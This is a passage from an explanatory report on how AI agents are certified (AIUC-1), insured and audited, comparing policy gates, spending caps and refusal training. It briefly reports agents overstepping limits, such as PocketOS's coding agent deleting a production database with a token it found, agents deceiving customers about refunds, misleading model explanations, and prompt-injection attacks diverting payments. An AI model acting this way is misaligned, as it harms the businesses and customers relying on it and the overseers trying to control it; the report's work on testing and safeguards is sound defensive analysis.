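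The certificate may still deserve some credit. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its production database, hadn't realised what its access token allowed. A management system that regularly reviewed credentials might have caught this before the deletion. But the credit would only be for a better chance of finding bad settings.

### The requirements of AIUC-1

AIUC launched its standard for individual agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. Zeltser describes its positioning as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", after the widely used attestation of a service company's general controls. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version, divided into six domains:

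| Domain | Requirements | Examples that matter at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Limit the agent's data access to what the task needs (A003) |
| Security | 9 | Outside testing with adversarial inputs (B001); prevent unauthorised agent actions (B006) |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, including deception (C003) |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003); outside testing of tool calls (D004) |
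| Accountability | 15 | Name someone responsible for each change (E004); log activity (E015) |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use for cyberattacks (F001) |

Some requirements are optional, but myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing* lists the company's own tests before release (C002) as mandatory for every kind of system. Outside tests of tool calls (D004) are also mandatory, but they are listed under "automation", so a chatbot without tools can presumably skip them.

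D003, the requirement closest to the payment tool, calls for safeguards that keep tool calls from executing unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. B006 is similar, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes it as preventing actions "beyond the intended scope and authorized privileges". Neither text requires the limit to sit outside the model.

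The evidence for D003 mostly settles that question. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board lists it as the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls (D003.1), rate or transaction limits (D003.2), and records of the calls (D003.3). A shop whose only safeguard was an instruction telling the model to refund the original card would have very little of this evidence. Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is a supplemental control, so a shop could apparently earn the certificate without anyone approving its large refunds.

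### Testing the agent as a whole

AIUC-1 also requires evidence from attacks on the agent. For B001, qualified outsiders try adversarial inputs and prompt injections. For D004, they try at least every three months to make the agent misuse its tools. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists the evidence as a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings, and a record of repairs with deadlines. The list includes no pass rate or minimum number of attempts, so two agents with the same certificate could have very different failure rates, and a buyer needs the reports to compare them.

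These tests don't give refusal training separate credit. If a tester asks for a refund to a stranger's card and no money moves, the agent passes, whether the model refused or the payment system blocked the call. The tool-call records specified in D003 could help an assessor tell the two apart, because only the blocked call would appear in them. An assessor who found many blocked calls would know that the payment system, rather than the model, was stopping most of the improper refunds, and that a mistake in the system's rules could let many of them through.

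AIUC-1 contains few requirements about the model's own training. The requirement for checks on model suppliers (E006) covers data handling, personal data, security and legal compliance. E017 requires the company to keep model cards, which describe each model. Neither covers how often the model obeys hidden instructions, so the model's robustness counts mainly through the tests of the finished agent.

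The standard does cover some harm that an agent can do without exceeding its permissions. Requirement C003 covers deceptive content, so an agent that falsely told customers their refund was with Finance would fail it even though it made no payment. Requirement C010 calls for third parties to test for harmful outputs, including deception, at least every three months.

Zeltser is less confident about this part of the standard and warns that documentation alone can satisfy the requirements in the safety and society domains. In the January version, the society domain, which covers cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, has no requirement of its own for outside testing. An assessor would have to look elsewhere for evidence that an agent refuses to help with a cyberattack.

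### How an agent gets its certificate

Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps close them, and runs the technical tests. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows belong to it. The refund shop could have its agent certified with the payment tool but leave out an email connector that it added for convenience. A buyer therefore has to compare the certified scope with the agent it will use, down to the model version.

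AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Intercom, a software company with a certificate for its customer-service agent, Fin. Quarterly updates let AIUC respond quickly to new attacks, but they mean that two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

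### The firm that writes the standard and sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The nearest precedent he finds is credit rating agencies, which earn their fees from the companies they judge. This arrangement helped push ratings too high before the 2008 crash.

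Another problem is that, by Sigman's account, the AIUC team helps a company repair its safeguards and then tests whether they work. Although AIUC is a separate company from the agent's supplier, a tester who advised on a gate's rules may share the designer's blind spots and has a reason to hope that the advice was good.

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and AIUC accredits the auditor, which may make the auditor a weaker check. For ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation comes from an outside body. Zeltser points out that firms competing for repeat business have hurt the credibility of SOC reports with "fast and easy" promises. Suppliers also help shape the standard. Intercom describes itself as a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, and a consortium with more than 50 founding members has a say in it. It makes sense to consult suppliers because they know a lot about how agents fail, but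 they have an interest in requirements they can already meet.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes a loss that AIUC has insured, AIUC loses money. In this it differs from the rating agencies, which mostly didn't hold the bonds they rated. A certifier that pays for its mistakes also has a reason to find out how often agents fail.

The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps and how many certified companies buy its insurance. An insurer can pass much of its risk to others, and certification fees arrive long before most claims do. The incentive is weakest for harms that rarely lead to a claim. A customer who believes a false story about a delayed refund may never ask for compensation, so the insurer has little financial reason to test carefully for that lie.

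In October, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The partnership would answer part of the objection if the AICPA ended up supervising the auditors, but AIUC's other roles would still conflict.

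### What AIUC told the Financial Stability Board

AIUC argued in its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft on responsible AI adoption that assessing the foundation model alone is not enough. AIUC had a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is correct. The same model, GPT-6 Sol, can empty an account if it has an unlimited payment tool but not if it has no payment tool.

AIUC also suggested measures of how much damage an agent could do, including the largest transaction it can make, how fast it can make transactions, how many sensitive records it can reach, and how long people would need to detect and reverse an error. An assessor can work out most of these without knowing how often the model misbehaves. Another suggested measure, how many institutions use the same model or platform, is about the model, because an attack that works on one bank's agent could work on many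 others at the same time.

The Board's draft treated a record of the model's reasoning as useful evidence, and AIUC objected. A model's displayed reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, as an annex to the draft acknowledges. AIUC wants institutions to rely on records of what happened, such as tool calls and their results, the permissions in use, the policy gate's decisions and human approvals. It would accept the model's own explanations as a supplement if they are treated as unverified.

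That is good advice for reconstructing an incident, since an investigator who trusted Claude Mythos 5's explanations in AISI's replays would often have concluded that the victim was simulated. But from their actions alone, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 would have looked equally safe in AISI's tests. Only their reasoning showed that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected to fail. An institution that wants to credit a model's behaviour therefore has some reason to keep a record of the reasoning, even if it can't fully trust it.

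AIUC also asked for a list of changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, fine-tuning, different safety settings, new tools and higher transaction limits. The assessor would recheck only the affected controls if the company could show that the rest had not changed. That is easy to show for a payment tool with its own code and credentials, but much harder for a model, because retraining it on one task can change how it behaves on another.

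### Connecticut asks insurers for both

In December 2026 Connecticut proposed rules for insurers that use AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that insurers would have to keep testing these systems and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. The rules would apply to insurers' own use of AI, for example when an agent decides whether to pay for a damaged roof, and not to the cover they sell for other companies' agents.

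Testing and a mechanism that responds to unauthorised actions could not replace each other. A claims agent that wrongly rejects valid claims is doing a job it has permission to do, so the mechanism may never react, but testing could reveal the pattern. If an attacker persuades the agent to change a policyholder's bank details, earlier test results won't stop the change.

The protection a rule provides depends on what it counts as halting an action. A policy gate blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, while a stop button prevents only the agent's later actions, once someone has noticed a problem. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database with a single call, so a stop button would not have prevented the deletion. A rule that accepted either control would give insurers the same credit for very different protection.

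Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state insurance supervisors, is broadening a pilot programme for evaluating how insurers use AI.

### Approval by simulation

Researchers have proposed schemes that go further in each direction. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes approving an agent largely on its behaviour in simulated cases. The certificate begins with an operating envelope, which specifies the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. Software then generates test cases from a formal description of the industry and its regulations.

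For each regulation, the software generates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the software also generates cases just above and below it. For example, if the shop limited refunds to $200, the software would try $199 and $201. It also tests attacks such as prompt injections and requests for forbidden data. Based on the results, the verdict is approved, conditional or rejected.

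This scheme counts architectural limits mostly as part of the agent's description. An agent that only suggests actions for a person to approve needs fewer test cases and a lower pass mark than one that acts alone. The reduced testing is clearly credit for an architectural limit, but it assumes that the person reads the suggestions.

A single pass mark across all hazards is risky. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain a hidden demand to pay an attacker, and approves agents that pass at least 95%. An agent that obeyed all 50 demands and handled everything else correctly would be approved. The assessor would need a separate pass mark for each hazard, and a much stricter one for a hazard that could empty an account.

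A pass rate is also a poor measure of compliance with rules that the agent must never break. Tuan and Sanyal give two examples for a bank's compliance agent: it must verify a customer's identity before opening an account record, and it must never tell customers that the bank has reported them as suspicious. A gate could enforce the identity check every time. The second rule is harder to enforce from outside the agent because the agent could reveal the report in many different ways. Simulation is more useful for that rule, even though it can only produce a failure rate.

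The pilot evaluated test cases more than agents. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 cases for finance, insurance and healthcare in the US and Vietnam, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the common approach of inventing typical users. Its advantage over asking a model to write test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements went untested, so an agent with a perfect score could still have broken many of them.

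Simulation revealed a fault that neither permission controls nor better refusal training would have prevented. At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. Someone had misconfigured the rule for converting names, so it dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent had the right permissions and was carrying out its assigned task.

### Approval of each action

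Salfeld-Nebgen, who proposed the signed statements from independent sources, would give the model no credit. In this design the agent can't carry out a high-risk action itself. It declares the proposed action and receives a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. Every statement it collects must contain the identifier, so the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier request. A central service checks the signatures, applies fixed rules and refuses the request if anything is missing.

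For example, before an agent can release new software to customers, the testing service must confirm that all tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code. The review service must confirm two approvals and no open comments, and the security scanner must report no serious vulnerabilities. The release goes ahead only if these statements satisfy the rule, regardless of the agent's motive or the quality of its code.

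A similar rule might have saved PocketOS's database. The hosting company could have required a signed statement that a recent backup existed under a separate login, and another that a staff member had requested the deletion. But this would have worked only if no token allowed the agent to delete the database directly. A company also has to decide in advance which actions are risky enough to need evidence, and PocketOS's agent treated the deletion as a routine repair in a test environment.

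Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype but reports no error rates, so the case for the design rests on its logic and on the long use of similar checks in medicine and other professions. Collecting several statements for each action takes time and engineering work, so the design is poorly suited to high-volume routine operations. A shop that pays 2,000 refunds a day might use it for the few above $500 and leave the rest to an ordinary gate.

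The two schemes also differ when the company changes models. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate applies to one version of an agent, so the company has to rerun the simulations after an upgrade. Salfeld-Nebgen's rules don't depend on which model makes the request, so the company could change models without collecting new evidence about the governed actions. But it wouldn't learn whether the new model had started to give customers bad advice.

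## How insurers price safeguards for AI agents

Unlike a certifier, an insurer has to put a price on an agent's safeguards, and it loses money if it gives them too much credit.

### From a questionnaire to a policy

Suppose the refund shop applies for cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as ransomware attacks. The shop answers questions about its security, and an underwriter at the insurer reviews the answers.

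An underwriter can reject an application immediately because a control is missing. If the underwriter goes ahead, the premium starts with the expected annual loss, and the insurer adds its expenses and a charge for uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, an expected loss of $20,000, expenses of $8,000 and an uncertainty charge of $12,000 give a premium of $40,000. A safeguard can lower the expected loss, and it can also lower the uncertainty charge if it makes losses easier to predict.

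The underwriter also sets a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the shop pays. Exclusions remove certain losses from coverage, such as refunds that an agent issued without human approval. The underwriter can therefore credit a safeguard through these terms instead of a discount. A shop with a well-restricted payment tool might pay the same $40,000 but get a higher limit or avoid an exclusion.

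*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that, in practice, insurers still struggle to tell how risky one client is compared with another, so their terms don't always give careless companies a strong reason to improve. Insurance still seems to influence security spending. In one survey the paper cites, 76% of companies had invested more in security to apply for cover.

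### How multi-factor authentication became a condition of cover

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the best precedent for how insurers might treat a safeguard for agents, because insurers have asked about it for years and can compare the answers with claims. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in.

Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019, and some companies found cyber insurance nearly impossible to buy. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, lists 12 controls that insurers came to treat as minimum requirements, including multifactor authentication. A company that lacked any one of them risked being denied coverage.

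Until then, companies had mostly relied on expert opinion to judge which controls worked. Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to its security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. Marsh describes the sample as "hundreds of responses", which Computer Weekly says came from customers in the US and Canada.

For each control, the study divided the share of companies without it that had an incident by the share of companies with it that had one. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

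| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security team or service that monitors for intrusions | 2.19 | 88% |
| Serious flaws patched within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing exercises for staff | 1.76 | 89% |
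| Email attachments tested in isolation | 1.56 | 75% |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) did surprisingly badly. The ratio was 1.25 for remote logins but only about 0.85 for administrator accounts and for sensitive data. Companies with MFA in those last two places had slightly more incidents, probably because companies with more to steal are keener to use it. Companies that used MFA in all three places did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

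The large figure for hardening rests on few companies. In the whole sample, 9.6% of companies had an incident, so a ratio of 5.58 implies an incident rate of about 8% with hardening and 45% without. If the sample was 500 companies, only 20 lacked hardening, and about nine of those had an incident. If only five had, the ratio would have been about 3.

The figure for administrator rights is more reliable because each group included many companies. Restricting those rights is also the closest of these controls to least privilege for an agent. The phishing exercises are the closest to refusal training, since they teach staff to turn down suspicious requests. The comparison is loose because staff are not language models. In this data, the exercises were a weaker predictor than limits on access but a stronger one than MFA. An underwriter who took the analogy seriously would give some credit to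 both access limits and refusal training.

These ratios show correlation, and careful companies tend to have several controls at once, so Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the ratios together. The study also relied on clients' own answers. If some companies wrongly claimed to have a control, the ratio probably understates how well that control works. Marsh McLennan, which conducted the study, earns money from arranging cyber insurance and advising on security.

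Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a later study of thousands of organisations, again ranks hardening first, with staff training fourth. Companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that almost every organisation now has some form of MFA, so having it no longer sets a company apart.

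A control can't earn a business a discount once every business has it. Spending caps on AI agents could become that common. A business that sets one early might get better terms, but in a few years insurers might refuse to cover businesses without one.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

Cyber insurers have mostly based their prices on clients' own accounts of their controls. A 2022 dispute showed that an inaccurate account can be costly for the client.

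International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA), and ICS's president signed a statement confirming it. Travelers issued a policy in April, with a limit of $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Ransomware hit the company in May. According to Browne Jacobson, another law firm, Travelers then discovered that MFA protected the company's firewall but not its server or other systems.

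Travelers asked a federal court on 6 July to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as if it had never existed. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers argued it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. The court did not have to rule on that argument because ICS agreed to the rescission. Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* dates the judgment to 26 August. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the agreement removed cover for all past, present and future claims, so ICS also lost cover for losses unrelated to MFA.

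The case set no legal precedent, but a shop could easily make the same mistake with an agent. In January it might truthfully tell its insurer that the agent can refund only the original card. In March a developer connects a second tool that can pay anyone. If a fraudster uses the new tool in June, the shop and the insurer will argue about whether the January statement was false or merely out of date.

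A claim about refusal training is harder to disprove than the shop's answer about the payment tool. If the shop had written that its model refuses fraudulent requests, one successful fraud would not disprove the claim, because even a robust model fails sometimes. An investigator can check the answer about the payment tool, which makes it more useful to the underwriter and riskier for the shop.

A vague question weakens that advantage. ICS did have MFA somewhere, and a company that has restricted only one of its agent's five tools could say it uses least privilege. An underwriter would learn more by asking which tools can move money, what the cap on each is and who can change that cap.

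### What insurers ask about agents

Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, cites the risk analytics firm CyberCube as saying that insurers are watching three things: whether agents have only the access they need, whether anything checks high-impact actions such as deletions before they happen, and whether the company can detect and respond to abnormal behaviour. Specialists also expect the size of losses to depend heavily on how quickly a company can restore its systems and data. PocketOS would have had trouble with the first two points because of the token its coding agent found.

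Greg Nelson, the chief executive of RSA, wants underwriters to ask for proof. RSA sells identity security software, so it has an interest in the answer. Hinton (2026), in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*, lists the evidence Nelson recommends:

- an inventory of agents, each with a named human owner who has recently confirmed it
- a tested time for revoking an agent's access, backed by logs and ideally under an hour
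- activity logs for each agent
- records showing that a named person approved high-impact actions, using MFA that resists phishing
- proof that each agent's permissions are limited to its task

Neither list includes how often the model obeys hidden instructions. An underwriter could at least ask which model the agent uses, a question the shop can answer in a minute. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, is much worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting hidden instructions.

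CyberCube's list covers what insurers look at and Nelson's covers what they should request, but neither shows how much a control such as a spending cap or a log would lower the premium. Some insurers instead treat an applicant's answers as a condition of cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that Beazley's underwriters now use structured questions about AI governance in this way. At AIUC, certification gives a company access to insurance, so at least part of the credit for a certificate is the chance to buy cover.

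Underwriters have little evidence to base a discount on. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that there is relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI. Marsh McLennan could compare questionnaires with a year of claims because enough clients had already had incidents. An insurer would need similar data on agents before it could say that a policy gate halves the expected loss.

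### Confidence and incidents in the RSA survey

RSA sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, which the research company Centiment ran online from 17 September to 17 October 2026. The respondents worked in nine countries for organisations with at least 2,500 employees, and they didn't know who had paid for the survey.

Among leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported a security incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. Hinton reports RSA's two explanations, which are that companies may have improved their controls and become more confident after an incident, or that they may be more confident than their controls justify. A third possibility is that companies with good records of their agents notice more incidents. An underwriter who charged confident companies more because of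 this survey could then be penalising those that are best at detecting incidents.

The number of agents may matter too. Overall, 40.7% of respondents reported an incident, but the rate was 65% at organisations with more than 10,000 agents and 19% at those with fewer than 100. Respondents answered yes or no to whether an incident had ever happened, so a company with 50 incidents counted the same as a company with one. The survey also didn't define "AI agent" or "security incident". Nelson concedes that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot, and doesn't treat the 40.7% as proof that agents acted on their own.

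The loss figures show how an underwriter could misread such data. Among organisations that had suffered an identity-related incident, 26% of those that had also had an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, compared with 8% of the others. After RSA adjusted for the number of agents, the gap narrowed to about 21% against 9%. Among organisations with fewer than 100 agents, it almost disappeared. The losses also covered every type of incident the respondent had reported, so nobody can tell how much of them agents caused.

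The most useful result for an underwriter is probably how long companies take to stop an agent. RSA (2026) reports that 78.6% of organisations need an hour or more to revoke a compromised agent's access, or can't do it at all. More than a quarter need over a day. Organisations that needed more than a week had an incident rate of 70%, against 22% for those that needed less than an hour. RSA doesn't claim that slow revocation causes incidents, but slow revocation does make them more expensive. If a hijacked agent can pay out at most $1,000 an hour, a company loses up to $1,000 more if it takes an hour to stop the agent after noticing, and up to $168,000 more if it takes a week.

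### Which policy covers an agent's mistake

Even a safe agent can be hard to insure if its mistakes don't fit the wording of a policy. Most cyber policies assume that losses come from a security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. But an agent can cause a loss by using access that someone deliberately gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) starts from the case of PocketOS, where nobody attacked the company and the agent was doing a routine job.

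Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that nobody designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). After AI developers disclosed that their agents had attacked real companies during tests, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began to review their policy wording. Claims Journal reported in August that most insurers were clarifying how existing cover applies to AI and adding few exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover. In September it added a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policies that expressly deals with AI-related events (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*,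 2026).

QBE's position helps a shop if a hidden instruction makes its agent leak the customer database. It may not help if the agent grants thousands of undeserved refunds, because there is no conventional cyber incident. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. Harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions is therefore difficult to insure under a cyber policy, as well as difficult to prevent with a policy gate.

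The shop may not be able to rely on its general liability policy instead, because insurers are preparing to remove AI from many standard policies. CSIS, a US think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers can use an approved exclusion but don't have to.

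A blanket exclusion gives no credit to any safeguard. A shop whose payment tool has no destination field loses its cover, and so does a shop that relies on its model to refuse fraudsters. CSIS objects that insurers used to improve safety by offering cover in exchange for better practice, and that withdrawing from AI removes this incentive.

Specialist policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL provide some of the missing cover, insuring against AI models that underperform, produce false information or infringe intellectual property. These losses come from the model's output, and a permission setting does little to prevent them. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, so evidence about behaviour already counts in this part of the market. The amounts are small, however, with specialist limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according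 to CSIS.

The two kinds of insurers credit different safeguards. A cyber underwriter pays mainly for break-ins, leaks and outages, so it can reasonably concentrate on access. A specialist who covers bad answers has to measure how often the AI gives them. A shop with both policies might get credit for its payment tool from the cyber underwriter and for its model's accuracy from the specialist.

### Why a cap is easier to price than a refusal rate

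In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, AI failed three of them outright, because insurers can't determine the largest possible loss, can't estimate how often losses will occur and can't see what their clients are doing. A spending cap helps insurers determine the largest loss, and a measured refusal rate helps them estimate how often losses will occur.

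Insurers have more use for a solution to the first problem, as two hypothetical shops show. Shop A has a very robust model but no cap. An attack succeeds once in 1,000 years on average and costs $5 million. Shop B has a weaker model, and an attack succeeds every other year on average, but a cap limits each loss to $10,000. Both shops have an expected annual loss of $5,000.

An insurer with 100 clients like Shop B can expect about 50 claims a year, costing $500,000 in total. Even a very bad year with 70 claims would cost $700,000. If the insurer has underestimated how often attacks succeed, it will find out within a year and can raise its prices.

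With 100 clients like Shop A, the insurer expects one claim in ten years, so a single claim equals a decade of expected losses. The insurer also learns very slowly whether its estimate was right. If attacks succeed ten times as often as it assumed, its average annual loss is $5 million instead of $500,000, but it still has a 37% chance of seeing no claim in the first year. A robustness score from a developer's tests could easily be wrong by a factor of ten once attackers adapt.

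An insurer can protect itself from a $5 million loss by setting a policy limit of $1 million, but Shop A then has to pay the other $4 million. The cap at Shop B protects both the shop and the insurer. With a deductible of $10,000 per attack, the insurer would never pay for this kind of loss, and Shop B might decide it doesn't need cover for it.

A cap can't limit harm that nobody can count, such as false statements to customers. The insurer has to estimate how often those losses will occur, so a good estimate of the model's behaviour is worth paying for.

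Insurers may be well placed to test how well models resist attacks. A single shop can't afford 300,000 test attacks, but an insurer with thousands of clients on the same model could commission the tests once and use the results in every policy. CSIS mentions a precedent in American car insurance. Insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and manufacturers have long designed cars with its crash-test ratings in mind. Similar ratings for models would let insurers charge a shop using GPT-6 Astra less than one using GPT-6 Sol. Insurers would have to repeat the tests for each new release and allow for differences between the test setup and a client's agent.

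### One model, many claims

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects ten claims, or $1 million in losses. If it collects $2 million in premiums, claims will exceed premiums in fewer than one year in 500.

Suppose all 1,000 clients use agents built on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that someone finds a message that works on all of them. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $100 million at once, which is 50 years of premiums. CSIS argues that such losses are more like those from terrorism or a pandemic than those from ordinary accidents, and that the usual practice of spreading risk through reinsurance (insurance for insurers) doesn't work for them.

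Refusal training is shared in this way, because every client of a model gets the same training and the same weaknesses. Controls that each client sets up separately can break the link between clients' losses. The table shows the cost of one such attack, assuming that each client's own gate has a 90% chance of stopping it and each client's own cap limits the loss to $5,000.

| Clients' safeguards when the model fails | Expected claims | Total loss |
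|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $100 million |
| Separate gates | 100 | $10 million |
| Separate caps | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Separate gates and caps | 100 | $500,000 |
| 600 clients share a platform whose gate and caps also fail; the rest have their own | 640 | $60.2 million |

The last row is the most worrying because most shops will probably buy their gate as part of an agent platform, and a faulty update or a bad default setting could then disable it for every customer. In Microsoft's draft gateway, for example, an empty allow list permits every tool that isn't on the deny list. If a platform supplied that setting to 600 shops and they never changed it, all 600 gates would have the same flaw. A cap set at each shop's own bank would still work if the platform failed, unless the shops all used the same bank.

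An insurer that knows which model and platform each client uses can limit how many clients it accepts on any one of them. Asking clients whether they have a policy gate doesn't reveal these shared dependencies, since 600 clients can truthfully say yes while all relying on the same gate. Insurers learn more by asking who supplies the gate and who controls its updates.

Some insurers are considering the blunter solution of excluding some AI losses from cover. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, which supplies data and standard wording to insurers, told Reuters that the exclusions under discussion include events where one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would protect the insurer but leave its clients without cover when refusal training fails most widely. CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to share catastrophic losses of this kind, as it does for nuclear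 accidents.

The clients may not be able to recover the money from the model's developer either. According to CSIS, developers limit their liability by contract, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance. If the 1,000 clients lost $1 million each, their losses would total $1 billion, more than three times that amount.

Cyber specialists told Snape that AI is unlikely to directly cause widespread catastrophic losses in the near term, because many companies still use agents only in limited or experimental ways. The risk will grow as more companies give agents access to payments and production systems. This risk is the best reason for an insurer to care about refusal training, even when each client has a good cap. A more robust model makes the shared failure less likely for every client that uses it, which no client can achieve by improving its own gate.

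## Checking that a credited safeguard works and keeps working

An insurer that charges less because of a spending cap needs the cap to be in force on the day of an attack, which may come ten months after the shop described the cap on a form. A certifier has the same problem between annual audits. Financial auditors have long dealt with it because they have to judge both whether a company's internal checks existed and whether they worked.

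### Good design and good operation

The US audit regulator's standard on financial controls, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect errors and fraud when competent people operate it as prescribed, and the operation is effective if people do operate it that way. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve every large refund. The design is sensible, but if the manager went on holiday in March and set up a script to approve everything, the control didn't operate that month.

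SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's general controls, come in two types that follow this distinction. Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* explains that Type 1 covers the controls' design and Type 2 also covers their operation. A Type 1 report on the shop's policy gate, dated 1 June, would mean an auditor judged the gate well designed on that day. A Type 2 report for January to June would mean the auditor also tested how it worked over those six months.

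According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results. A buyer should read about both the tests and results, because financial auditors can call a control effective despite occasional lapses, and one lapse in a payment gate could be expensive.

Refusal training doesn't fit this distinction well, because nobody can tell from its design which requests the model will refuse.

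Auditors also rank their methods of testing a control. From weakest to strongest, they can ask staff about it, watch it in use, inspect the records, or perform it again themselves. The PCAOB doesn't accept asking alone as sufficient evidence. An auditor also can't infer that a control works from an absence of errors. If the shop goes a year without diverted refunds, its gate may be good, or it may be that no competent fraudster has tried to get past it.

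Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, turns similar ideas into a ladder for controls:

| Level | What someone has established | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists and is on record | A design document mentions a policy gate |
| Designed | It works outside the model, fails safely, and the model controls no way round it | An engineer has reviewed the gate's rules and access |
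| Observed | Its measured performance meets a threshold set in advance | The gate has blocked enough forced payments |
| Verified | An independent party has confirmed the measurements | A certifier has checked the tests |

For serious harms, Srivastava would give a control no credit below the third level and would expect it to reach the fourth. Nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions, and its worked example is an invented refund agent. But requiring these levels would stop a company from earning credit for a control that exists only in a document.

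### Testing the policy gate

An assessor first has to establish that every payment goes through the gate. One way is to compare a month of the bank's outgoing payments with the gate's log. A payment with no matching approval took another route. This comparison finds only routes used that month, so the assessor also needs to list every credential that can move money and have a capable model search for other ways around the gate.

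The assessor then makes the gate fail on purpose, by disconnecting the customer records or flooding the gate with requests. The gate should refuse every payment it can't check. If it answers slowly on busy days and the payment service treats no answer as approval, unchecked payments would go through during the Christmas rush, even if the gate had passed every test on a quiet afternoon.

An agent's actual permissions often differ from the documented ones. The assessor can export the permissions granted by the agent's credential, compare them with the approved list, and try an action that isn't on the list on a copy of the system.

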